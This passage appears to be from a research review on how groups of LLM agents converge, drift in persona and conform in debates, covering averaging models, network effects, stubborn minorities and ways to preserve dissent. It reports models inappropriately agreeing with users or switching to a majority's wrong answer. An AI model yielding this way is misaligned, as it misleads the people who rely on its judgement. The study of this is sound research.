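According to Qian, Estornell and Liu (2024) found that debates among similar models can settle on a shared majority view. A simple model (not theirs) shows why this might happen and what it depends on. Let the odds that agent i chooses A over B be

$$\log\frac{P_i(A)}{P_i(B)} = b + w\,(n_A - n_B) + r_i$$

where b is the model's own leaning toward A, w is the weight of each message, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of messages that favour each answer, and $r_i$ is the effect of the agent's persona.

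Three copies of the model without personas have $r_i$ = 0. With b = 0.2 and w = 1, each agent chooses A with probability 77% if two messages favour A and one favours B. If two favour B and one favours A, each agent chooses B with probability 69%. The group tends to follow the majority in both cases, but is slightly more likely to do so when the majority favours A, the option the model already leans towards.

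This result assumes that all agents read the same messages, give them the same weight and have no strong personas. If one agent's persona adds 3 to its log-odds of choosing A and another's subtracts 3, then after a two-to-one split for A, the first chooses A about 99% of the time and the second about 14%. They usually still disagree, even though they are copies of the same model.

Copies may also find each other's answers unusually easy to accept. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that models readily adopted a group's word if they sometimes chose it unprompted, but ignored words with a very different meaning. A copy's answer is usually one the model might have given itself. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model further from its own view than one large step, and a conversation between copies could provide such a series.

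However, agents don't have to share a model to converge. Different models ended up with similar wording in Parfenova and colleagues' groups, and Ko and Geiping's mixed pairs wrote more similar final messages than the same models did in self-play. Mixing models mainly seems to make influence less equal. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, influence became highly asymmetric in groups of five different models, with Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large mediating between agents at the extremes.

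Qian's committees, made up of copies of one model, related models or unrelated models, would be a good test of shared leanings, but the agents rarely changed options, so there is little convergence to compare.

### The growing transcript

Before writing each message, an agent reads its persona instruction and the conversation so far. As the conversation grows, the persona becomes a smaller share of that text. With a persona of 100 tokens and messages of 200 tokens each, the persona makes up 20% of the text after two agents have each written one message, and 3% after each has written eight. The conversation may also become more agreeable, which makes the next message more likely to be agreeable too.

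These two effects are easy to confuse. If dilution is the problem, any long text should weaken the persona. If the content of the record matters more, a long neutral text should do little, while a short friendly one could have a large effect.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that agents talking to each other gradually stopped following their own instructions and began to follow their partner's. In each of 200 conversations, the team gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different instructions, such as "Always reply in French", and let them talk for eight rounds. At each round, the team replaced the partner's latest message with a test question and used a program to check whether the agent still followed its instruction. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its instructions.

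If both agents partly adopt each other's instructions, they behave more alike. But most of these instructions concerned language, format or character, and an agent that stops writing in French may still defend its side of a debate.

Li and colleagues suggest that agents drift from their instructions because they attend less to them. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the instruction stayed nearly constant within a message but dropped sharply between turns. If the share had fallen only because the text was getting longer, it would have declined steadily with every word. The team then raised the instruction's share from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, so that k = 0.5 turns a share of 4% into 20%. The agents followed their instructions better but lost some accuracy on an academic test.

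This shows that attention can affect how well a model keeps following an instruction. It doesn't establish that falling attention caused the drift, since extra attention might compensate for a different problem. Both models are also old.

Newer evidence suggests that content matters more than length. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user placed directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a persona also increased inappropriate agreement, even if the persona belonged to someone else. Long analytical text without a persona slightly reduced it.

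*ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in 23 frontier models during long coding sessions, measured against a control with filler text. The drift varied in size between models, and neither model family nor reasoning ability predicted it on its own. Compacting the earlier conversation didn't reliably undo the drift, and dilution alone doesn't easily explain that result. Restating the instruction counteracted the drift. However, the models read sessions they hadn't produced, so the results don't show how far each would drift in its own conversations.

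A common explanation for fading personas is that agents fall back into the role of the helpful assistant that their training gave them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure how close a model is to this role. They had three open models answer questions as themselves and as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded their activations. The assistant axis is the direction from the average character to the default assistant:

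$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reply's position along v indicates how assistant-like the model is when it writes.

Consistent with this explanation, pushing the activations of two base models toward the assistant end made the models increasingly describe themselves with words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". An agent that returned to the assistant role might well become more agreeable.

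But Lu and colleagues gave the model no persona, so they didn't test whether a model drifts from an assigned persona back to the assistant role. In their conversations, another model played the user. The model stayed close to the assistant role when helping with code or writing, and moved away from it when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI. Pushing models very far from the assistant role often produced mystical, theatrical prose. This resembles the "spiritual bliss" conversations, which also tended to turn to consciousness. Friendly debates may therefore be a move toward the assistant role and mystical exchanges a move away from it, in which case a return to that role wouldn't explain both.

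The model's position on the axis also depended more on the user's latest message than on gradual movement. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous one. Earlier messages can still matter because they influence what the user writes next.

If a growing record made agreement easier, disagreeing pairs should become more likely to agree with each turn. Simhi and colleagues fitted a Markov model to debates between opposed copies. The model keeps the chance of agreement constant, and it matched the debates reasonably well. This is evidence against a strong rise, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because the pairs that are easiest to persuade agree early, and the more stubborn pairs that remain could hide the increase.

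### Matching causes to phenomena

| Cause | Convergence | Directional drift | Tone drift | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Yes, if agents learn to yield | Yes, if they learn to agree with statements | Yes, if friendly replies build on each other | Yes, because training data and methods differ |
| Positive training text | No | Only if one answer sounds more positive | Explains a high level, but not a rise | Poorly, because much of the text is shared |
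| Copies of one model | Yes | Yes, toward the model's favoured answer | Only if the model already leans toward warmth | No, because it takes the different leanings as given |
| Growing transcript | Yes, if personas fade or mix | Only if agents have a leaning to fall back on | Yes, if each friendly message invites another | Not alone, because every model's transcript grows |

In the Ship of Theseus debates run by Cau and colleagues, directional drift seemed to come from the agents' shared tendency to agree rather than from a preference for one answer. Preference training is a plausible source of this tendency, but only a comparison with base models could show whether it exists before that training.

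A cause that affects every model equally can't explain why models behave so differently under the same instructions. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that different models followed different patterns of opinion change. A pull toward a shared opinion best described gemini-3.7-flash in four of five runs, while movement toward the extremes best described claude-sonnet-5 in all five. Averaging with an anchor to the first opinion best described gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5. Models also differ in how well they keep their personas.

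Differences in what models know probably explain some of the variation in conformity on factual questions. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* found that conformity depended on what a model could verify for itself rather than on its size. Even when one other member of the group dissented with the correct answer, the 23 models switched to the majority's wrong answer on average on 15.3% of MMLU questions and 54.9% of SimpleQA questions.

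Agents can't settle a policy question by checking a fact, so differences in training are a more likely source of bias in those debates. To test this, researchers could train copies of one base model on different preference datasets, then run the same debate with each copy and with the original base model. Any differences in how the groups converge, drift or grow warmer in tone would come from the preference training.

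## Does it matter who talks to whom?

The links between agents affect how fast a group converges. They usually have little effect on the group's final average stance, but the effect can be large when one side has far more readers than expected for its size. Some networks also keep a group divided even though every agent agrees with its neighbours.

### Speed

When two agents give each other 20% and 40% of the weight in DeGroot averaging, the gap between them shrinks to 40% of its size every round. In a larger network, some disagreements shrink faster than others. A difference between two neighbours disappears quickly, but a difference between two distant parts of the network can last much longer. The slowest of these shrinks by a factor μ per round, where μ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of weights. (The largest is always 1 and corresponds to full agreement.)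 The time it takes for disagreement to halve is then

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\mu|}$$

With μ = 0.9, this takes 6.6 rounds. With μ = 0.5, it takes one.

Yazici and colleagues tested the formula on groups of 20 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each group spent 80 rounds discussing one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism or remote work. Each agent started out for, neutral on or against the topic. In most groups the program linked agents at random, with a link probability that varied between runs. The team instructed "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to give it 60%, and to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. The team converted the judge model's scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

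In 50 discussions about Bitcoin, dispersion fell nearly exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Groups with more links converged faster and ended closer together. Across 110 runs, the measured halving times closely matched the formula.

Self-weights also contribute to this match, because μ depends on them as well as on the links. A second number, the algebraic connectivity, depends on the links alone. Papers often use the same symbol, λ₂, for both, although they run in opposite directions: a well-connected network has a high algebraic connectivity and a low μ. If κ is the algebraic connectivity, and every agent has d neighbours and gives them a total weight of β, then in networks like those below

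$$\mu = 1 - \frac{\beta\kappa}{d}$$

For 20 agents that each keep 60% of the weight for themselves (β = 0.4), this gives:

| Network | κ | μ | Rounds to halve disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 0.10 | 0.980 | 35 |
| Ring, four neighbours each | 0.48 | 0.952 | 14 |
| Complete (everyone reads everyone) | 20 | 0.579 | 1.3 |

If the agents in the complete network kept 90% of the weight for themselves, μ would rise to 0.895 and halving would take 6.2 rounds, with no change in the links. Yazici and colleagues varied both the links and the self-weights, so the match is better evidence for the formula than for the effect of the network alone. Their comparison of sparse and dense groups is more direct evidence that links matter.

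The agents also had explicit instructions to behave like averagers. When the team removed the percentages from the instructions, the average final dispersion roughly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165. Agents without such instructions may not follow the formula as closely.

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that denser networks agree faster. Their groups of seven agents judged 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each agent read its neighbours' reports and gave an answer y (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence p. In most runs, a program then combined the answers:

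$$s_i = \frac{\alpha\, p_i y_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}$$

The sums run over agent i's neighbours, and the agent's new answer is "false" if $s_i$ is at least 0.5. Because the formula adds up the neighbours' contributions instead of averaging them, their combined influence grows with their number. With α = 0.75 and equal confidence, an agent's own answer has 60% of the weight if it has two neighbours but only 33% if it has six. Part of the effect of density is therefore built into the formula.

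The runs without the formula are more informative. In these, GPT-4o groups took 6.9 rounds to reach agreement when each agent had two neighbours and 5.0 when each had six. The same increase in neighbours reduced the number of rounds from 7.4 to 5.4 for GPT-3.5 groups and from 6.7 to 5.1 for Llama 3.3 groups. Agents in denser networks therefore agree faster even when they influence each other only through what they read.

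The same thing happened at α = 1, where the formula leaves out the neighbours and which the paper describes as "fully independent". The time to agreement for GPT-4o still fell from 5.0 rounds to 2.9 as the number of neighbours rose from two to six. The agents weren't independent, because they read their neighbours' reports before they answered.

### Where the group ends

Averaging theory predicts where opinions end up much less accurately than how fast they get there. In experiments by Yazici and colleagues, its forecast, a weighted average of the starting opinions, was typically off by 0.32 on the 0–1 scale. When the team sorted outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecast was correct 32% of the time, about the same as guessing.

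The forecast's 32% accuracy is less bad than it sounds. The agents' starting opinions were random, so in most groups they averaged out near the middle of the scale, and the forecast was usually close to neutral. The low accuracy therefore mostly means that about two thirds of the groups did not finish near neutral. It is weak evidence about whether groups that started more in favour also finished more in favour.

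A second set of 150 runs tests this better, because the groups started with large majorities for or against. On Bitcoin, groups that started against it tended to stay there, while groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted the other way, toward support. The starting majority therefore predicted the outcome poorly.

Dhayalkar asked how much the network affects the final average. The study's simulations of 10,000 agents used 27 networks, including small-world, random and scale-free ones, with algebraic connectivity from 0 to 5.49. For all eight models, algebraic connectivity and the average number of links explained 0% of the variation in the final average. The starting average and the share of stubborn agents explained up to 23%, depending on the model.

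Dhayalkar found a similar result in real groups of 12 agents arranged in a ring, a star, a small-world network or a complete network. The choice of network changed a model's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the choice of model changed it by up to 0.82. In the large simulations, the wording of the messages also mattered more than the choice of network. With the network and starting opinions held constant, the final average differed between wordings by a mean of 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

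The paper's title, *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, goes further than these results, which measure the final average. Connectivity explained none of that average, which is consistent with classical theory. In that theory, if all agents have equal influence, a ring of 20 and a complete network of 20 with the same starting opinions end at the same value, although the ring takes about 27 times as long to halve its disagreement. The results do contradict the theory's prediction that the average stays where it started, as do those of Yazici and colleagues. The two studies are compatible, because one finds that links affect speed and the other that they barely affect the final average.

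Dhayalkar has one finding that bears on speed. Under averaging, the gap between the highest and lowest opinion in a group can never grow, but in the real groups it grew in 5.9–25.6% of rounds, depending on the model. The paper correctly concludes that a connected network isn't enough to guarantee agreement. However, a single agent moving outward can widen this gap even while the rest of the group moves closer together. For the six larger models, more than 90% of the simulated groups without stubborn agents still reached consensus.

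The design may also understate the effect of density, because each agent read only one randomly chosen neighbour per round, even in a dense network. Hao and colleagues found that the number of peers matters a lot when an agent sees them all at once.

### Minorities and hubs

The network can change the opinion a group settles on if the best-connected agents favor one side. Suppose 12 agents form a star, where one hub reads and influences the other 11, and each agent gives half the weight to its own opinion. In DeGroot averaging, the hub then has as much influence on the final opinion as all the others combined. If the hub starts at 0.9 and the rest at 0.3, the group's average starts at 0.35 but settles at 0.6. A comparison that assigns starting opinions to agents at random will mostly miss this effect, because the hub is equally likely to get any of them.

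*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, a later version of the network experiment by Cau, Failla and Rossetti, contains a real case. The paper varies homophily from h = 0 (every link joins opposite camps) to h = 1 (every link stays within a camp). At h = 0.5, agents have no preference. The 100 agents again debated the Ship of Theseus, starting at "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree", and each setting had ten runs. These are the results for Llama 3.2:

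| Starting split (disagree/agree) | h = 0 | h = 0.25 to 0.75 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Fast shift to agreement | Shift to agreement, slower at higher h | Several stances coexist |
| 70/30 | Shift to agreement, without consensus | Weaker shift at 0.25; from 0.5, a mixture with many moderate and negative stances | Both camps mostly remain |
| 90/10 | Shift to agreement | Mostly on the disagreeing side | Disagreeing majority remains |

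In the bottom row, ten agreeing agents won over most of a group of 100 in one network and failed in the others. The network therefore had a large effect on where the group ended up, contrary to what Dhayalkar's title suggests.

Averaging theory explains much of this. At h = 0, every link joins an agreeing agent to a disagreeing one, so both camps have the same total number of links. When agents give equal attention to all their neighbours, each agent's lasting influence is proportional to its number of neighbours. The ten agreeing agents therefore hold half of the influence, although they are only a tenth of the group. On the paper's scale from 0 to 6, DeGroot averaging would move the group's average from 0.6 to 3. The Llama groups went further, and "agree" (5) became the most common stance. The additional movement is consistent with these agents being easier to persuade toward agreement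 than away from it.

None of this happened with Gemma 3. Its agents kept their stances in every network, whatever their neighbours wrote, unless they were also told how opinions were distributed among those neighbours. With this information, the 10% minority grew substantially at h = 0 but not at any higher level of homophily.

When Llama agents received the same information, agreement became the dominant stance in the 90/10 groups at every level of homophily except h = 1, including levels at which disagreement had persisted without the information. This is surprising because most agents in a network with no link preference would have learned that their neighbours disagreed with the statement, which should have strengthened the majority. The paper attributes the effect to peer pressure, but that doesn't explain why agents moved away from the view most of their neighbours held. With one statement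 and one network for each level of homophily and starting split, it's hard to say how general the result is.

Han and colleagues studied hubs that make the decision for the group. Six agents sent their judgments of a Snopes claim to a central agent, which answered once. When the hub and three of the other agents ran on GPT-4o and the remaining three on GPT-3.5, the hub was correct 82% of the time. With the two models swapped, the hub still received judgments from three agents on each model, but it was correct 77% of the time. The same swap between a large and a small Llama model gave 80% and 76%. They conclude that the hub's ability limits the group. This is plausible, but the differences are small and the standard errors could be as large as 9 points.

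Hubs also agreed more often with agents built on their own model. The GPT-4o hub's decision matched the GPT-4o agents in 87% of cases and the GPT-3.5 agents in 74%. Han and colleagues suggest that a hub is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. But copies of one model tend to give the same answers anyway, so a hub that ignored its reports would probably show the same pattern. Recording the hub's answer before it reads the reports would distinguish between the two explanations.

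Without a central decision-maker, average accuracy generally rose with the number of neighbours. For GPT-4o at α = 0.75, it rose from 79% to 85%. However, groups with more links and less self-reliance also made more errors with high confidence, so fast agreement can make the remaining mistakes harder to notice even when it helps on average.

### Agreement with neighbours but not with the group

A group can stay divided even when its network is connected and no agent disagrees much with those it reads. Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, showed this with 50 agents that estimated what time of day an event peaked, although it had no real peak time. The agents were arranged in a ring, and the hints they received before the first round ran around the 24-hour clock in ring order. In each later round, each agent read the estimates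 of its nearest five or seven neighbours on each side, with instructions to give equal weight to its own estimate and its neighbours'.

The team measured agreement across the whole group by treating each estimate as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face and averaging the arrows:

$$r = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{i\theta_j}\right|$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle of agent j's estimate and N is the number of agents. If everyone answers 09:00, r is 1. If four agents answer 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00, the arrows cancel and r is 0.

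The agents ran on gpt-5-mini, with reasoning effort set to minimal, low or medium. In all 20 runs at low or medium effort, neighbours gave similar times, but the group as a whole still covered the entire clock, with an average r of about 0.01. The agents stay spread out because the estimates each one reads average to its own time, which gives it no reason to move. For example, adjacent agents are about 29 minutes apart, so an agent at 12:00 reads estimates of roughly 11:31 and 12:29, along with others equally balanced on both sides.

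More reasoning made this stalemate more likely because it made the agents better at averaging. An agent that follows the instruction exactly moves halfway toward its neighbours' average. Agents moved 49% of the way at medium reasoning effort and 47% at low effort. At minimal effort they moved only 22% of the way and much more erratically, and these errors sometimes broke the stalemate.

When the team randomly rewired who read whom, keeping the number of neighbours the same for every agent, all 25 groups agreed on a single time. These groups used several models, but the gpt-5-mini ones ran only at minimal effort, so the contrast with the 20 divided groups isn't entirely due to the rewiring. Another comparison used only Qwen-2.5-72B and kept the number of neighbours constant. How closely agents agreed with their neighbours varied by 0.64 around the ring, on a scale from 0 to 1, but didn't vary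 at all in the rewired groups.

The ordered hints started the ring close to this pattern, with r already about 0.02, so the team shuffled the hints in a follow-up. Both medium-effort groups still ended up spread around the clock in order, so the pattern can form without ordered hints. Two runs are too few to tell how often it does.

This kind of stalemate depends on the clock being a circle. On a scale from "against" to "for", the most extreme agents have nobody beyond them, so averaging pulls them inward and the whole group eventually converges. Hirota and colleagues also tested a straight scale by having agents score short passages from 1 to 100. Rewiring again made agreement between neighbours more uniform, but they draw no conclusion about whether the scores became more accurate.

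On a straight scale, a network that converges slowly can still look permanently divided. After ten rounds, the sparse ring of 20 in the table above would have lost only about 18% of its slowest-shrinking disagreement, compared with more than 99% in the complete network. A researcher who stopped the experiment there might conclude that the ring had two stable camps. Hirota and colleagues found signs of the same dependence on the network in seven of their graphs. Differences in local agreement tended to take longer to disappear in graphs with lower algebraic connectivity (rank correlation 0.93).

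Measuring only whether local agreement is uniform would also have been misleading. In 90 of the clock runs, agents agreed with their neighbours to almost the same degree throughout the network, but in 36 of those runs the group had no common answer.

Complete homophily divides a group because no link connects the camps, so averaging would produce a separate agreement in each. The echo chambers in Wang and colleagues' clustered networks are a less extreme case, since some links still joined the camps.

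### Agents that never change their stance

In a connected DeGroot group, if one agent never changes its opinion, everyone else eventually adopts that opinion. Two experiments that tested whether stubborn language-model agents have this effect led to opposite conclusions.

In Dhayalkar's simulation of 10,000 agents, up to 10% were stubborn and always gave the claim under discussion a 0.95 probability of being true. They moved the final average by at most 0.15. The shift would have been much larger if agents had averaged their estimates with their peers'. If each agent gives half the weight to one random peer per round, and a tenth of those peers are stubborn, 30 rounds would move the other agents' average from 0.30 to about 0.81.

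Although the stubborn agents persuaded few others, they did seem to prevent consensus:

| Model | Groups in consensus, no stubborn agents | With 10% stubborn agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |

Dhayalkar describes the groups as fragmented, but the definition of consensus may account for much of the drop. A group counted as being in consensus if its standard deviation was below 0.12. Suppose the other 90% all agree on a value x. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, the standard deviation is

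$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}\,(0.95 - x) = 0.3\,(0.95 - x)$$

This exceeds 0.12 whenever x is below 0.55, so a group in which every persuadable agent rejects a myth would fail the test. The table is consistent with this, because the two models that lost the least consensus are the ones whose groups tend to believe the false claims and so end closer to 0.95. But this effect doesn't easily explain Llama's fall to 0% if that figure includes the true claim, on which Llama's groups end high. Reporting the spread among the persuadable agents alone would settle the question.

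*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) found a much stronger pull. Fifty agents built on Llama 3.2 discussed four policies for ten rounds, and every agent read all the others' opinions and reasons. Up to ten agents stayed at +2 (strongly agree) but wrote new arguments every round. The rest started at −1, 0 or +1 and could move by at most one point per round. The table shows how far these agents moved on average. "Anchored averaging" is the paper's own baseline, a Friedkin-Johnsen model. "Simple averaging" is what would happen if these agents started at an average of 0 and each adopted the mean opinion of everyone else in every round.

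| Biased agents | Anchored averaging | Simple averaging | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
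| 10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

Ten biased agents shifted the other agents' opinions on all four topics. On AI regulation, they shifted the others by 1.49 points, while groups without biased agents barely moved. On the other three topics, groups drifted toward agreement by 0.66 to 0.78 points even without biased agents, and ten of them added another 1.13 to 1.23 points. On climate, though, the shift was smaller with two biased agents than with none.

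The paper concludes that language amplifies the influence of a minority, because the agents moved much further than its baseline predicts. But in every round that baseline gives half the weight to each agent's first opinion, which keeps the predicted opinions from moving far. On AI regulation, the language-model agents moved less at every level of bias than they would have under simple averaging. The results show that a persistent minority can move these agents a long way, but not that it influences them more than it would influence agents that simply average opinions.

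Berjawi and colleagues also report that the neutral agents' arguments came to resemble those of the biased agents, even where the neutral agents' opinions had moved only moderately. They measured this similarity with embeddings at the end of the discussion. Embedding similarity and opinion shift have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether wording converged more than opinion did.

Exposure probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. With 10% stubborn agents, each of Dhayalkar's agents would meet a stubborn peer about three times in 30 rounds and see only a number. In Berjawi and colleagues' experiment, each neutral agent read ten extreme opinions every round, all with reasons, from the ten biased agents. The minority was also twice as large, and on three of the four topics it pushed in the direction the model was already drifting. Berjawi and colleagues suggest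 repeating their experiment with the biased agents at −2, which would show how much of the agents' influence depends on pushing in the same direction as the drift. Letting each agent read only one random peer per round would show how much depends on reading the whole minority's opinions at once.

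## What preserves disagreement in a group

Easy agreement does harm when people treat it as evidence. City planners, for example, may use agents to simulate how residents would react to a new road. If the simulated opponents give in after two rounds, the planners will underestimate the opposition. A panel of models that checks an answer can also mislead, because its unanimity looks like several confirmations but may be one opinion repeated.

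*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well consensus indicates the quality of a debate. People read pairs of simulated debates about city planning or politics and chose the one with the better deliberation. Consensus predicted their choice in only 51–57% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On exam questions, the correlation between consensus and a correct final answer was 0.17–0.20.

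An agent that ignores everything it reads preserves disagreement, but a useful agent resists bad arguments and accepts good ones. On questions with a known answer, researchers can check this by counting how often agents abandon correct answers and how often they correct wrong ones. Stubborn agents do both less often, whereas a good intervention prevents many new errors but few corrections.

Policy questions have no answer key, so Pitre and colleagues score the debate itself. Their "engagement" score is the average of

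$$q \times |\Delta x|$$

where Δx is the change in an agent's stance from one round to the next, and q is a judge model's rating of its reasoning from 0 to 1. This detects agents that never move, but it can't distinguish reasoned disagreement from stubbornness. An agent that answers every objection well and keeps its stance scores 0, as does one that repeats a slogan. Reporting q separately would help.

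Another of their scores detects sudden collapse by dividing the largest single-round fall in dispersion by the total fall. If dispersion falls by 1.0 over a debate and 0.9 of that happens in one round, the score is 0.9, and the agents probably didn't work through their differences gradually.

### When agents need to agree

The goal in a coordination problem is agreement. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* studied one such problem, a game in which 36 agents each choose red or blue for up to 50 rounds and see only their neighbours' choices. Half of the agents prefer red and half prefer blue. If all 36 settle on one colour, those who prefer it earn £0.20 and the others earn £0.15. Otherwise, nobody earns anything.

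gpt-5.6-sol played in only six of the settings, none of which allowed messages to the whole group. It reached consensus in 129 of 180 games, while six open models did so in 2 of 1,080 games in the same settings. Across all settings, the open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games. Groups of people in similar experiments reached consensus in 18–95% of games, depending on the setting.

The open models' disagreement often looked like stubbornness. When agents could message the whole group, those built on Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B sent no messages and never reached consensus. In one of these settings, the 72B agents kept their preferred colour in every round of all 30 games and earned nothing. The gpt-5.6-sol agents followed their neighbours' majority more closely and told each other about distant parts of the network. But without messages, they never reached consensus on a network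 of nine tightly linked groups of four.

Private messages also preserved disagreement. Mistral Large agents reached consensus in 28 of 30 games when they could message only the whole group, but in 13 of 30 when they could also message a single neighbour. Failing to reach consensus is a drawback in this game, but a designer who wants to preserve several views might allow private messages.

The experiment doesn't show that competing incentives cause disagreement, because no game paid the same for both colours. The incentive to hold out was also small, since an agent risked £0.15 to gain another £0.05. The paper reports that games with more stubborn moves were less likely to end in consensus. But it counts a move as stubborn when an agent differs from most of its neighbours, so groups that fail to agree will contain more such moves almost by definition.

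### Private answers and short discussions

A simple way to protect independent views is to have agents answer before they read each other's messages. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, did this with groups of ten copies of a small model (7 to 8 billion parameters) on hard mathematics and science questions. Each agent then revised its answer twice. In the debates, it read its nine peers' answers and reasoning, while in a no-discussion control it saw only its own earlier answer.

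Having agents start privately didn't prevent conformity. Agreement rose as high as 90.1% in the debates, and agents adopted the most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two peers' responses. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the control and was no more accurate. Two of the three models answered only 100 questions per test, with a margin of error of up to 9.8 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

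Private answers are more useful if the system records them and counts the votes before discussion begins. This keeps the original split visible, but it can't show which dissenting answers rest on good reasons.

Stopping discussions early has a similar effect and saves tokens. Becker found that performance fell in longer discussions on every task except questions that need several steps of strategic reasoning. But agents discussed harder examples for longer, so the difficulty of those examples may explain part of the decline. Many of Becker's groups agreed within two turns, so a limit on discussion length would have to be very short to preserve much disagreement. Restricting which messages agents could read slowed their agreement without much effect on performance.

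### Hiding who holds a view, and how many

In a typical debate prompt, labels tell the agent which answer is its own and which is a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels. They measured how often an agent that disagreed with a peer adopted the peer's answer, minus how often it kept its own. In their model, this gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}$$

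where each α is the agent's prior belief in an answer, each w is the weight that comes from the label, and A is the total weight over all answers. Without labels, the two values of w are equal, and only the beliefs matter.

On medical exam questions, labelled Qwen2.5-32B agents adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own in 19.2%. Without labels, they adopted the peer's answer in 51.2% and kept their own in 48.8%. Labels shifted agents toward their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test.

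A gap near zero is almost guaranteed when copies of a model can't tell which answer is their own, because even choosing between the two at random would produce no gap. The effect on errors is more informative. In the same test, removing the labels reduced switches from right to wrong by 64.3% and switches from wrong to right by only 14.9%, which suggests better judgement rather than stubbornness. It should also raise accuracy unless, with the labels present, switches from wrong to right were more than 4.3 times as common as switches from right to wrong. That is improbable for agents that followed their peers so often.

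This result seems to conflict with Hu and Qu's finding that a wrong answer swayed models more when it had no speaker than when it came from named people. But those models could still see which answer was their own. Hiding a peer's name may do little unless the agent's own answer is anonymous too.

The number of supporters also matters. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently on its own. Before answering, the model read three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer.

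| How the arguments appeared | Share of answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| As three unnamed perspectives | 35.8% |
| The same, plus a line saying that all three agree | 81.0% |
| With the models' names and the line about agreement | 75.8% |
| The same as the previous row, but as the model's own earlier messages | 97.8% |

Leaving out the line that announced the tally more than halved the errors without using more tokens. A system can therefore pass on each argument without the tally. However, the peers in this comparison were always wrong, so it doesn't show how many useful corrections would also be lost.

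In the same experiment, base models from four model families yielded at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this kind of yielding. This agrees with the results of Zhu and colleagues.

### Dissenters and designated critics

Kumarappan and Mujoo also added one agent that argued for the correct answer. This reduced the share of answers that became wrong by 54–73 percentage points, whether the arguments appeared as a user's message, the model's own earlier messages or the output of a tool. The best of five instructions to resist peers reduced this share by 65 points against the pressure it was designed for, but by only 14–28 points in other situations.

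The dissenter gave the model a reason to keep its answer, so the preserved disagreement was at least partly reasoned. But this dissenter was always right. A designated critic usually doesn't know the correct answer, and will sometimes argue against the truth if it has to oppose every majority. The experiment therefore shows what a well-informed critic could achieve, and an ordinary critic would probably achieve less.

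Other ways of instructing agents to differ have had mixed results. Telling agents to stand firm seemed to backfire in Baltaji and colleagues' debates, but giving them group identities widened the spread of opinions in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' debates. Stubborn agents can also pull a group to their side, and a moderator that pushes for consensus can weaken the effect of contrarian instructions.

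### Mixing models and varying agreeableness

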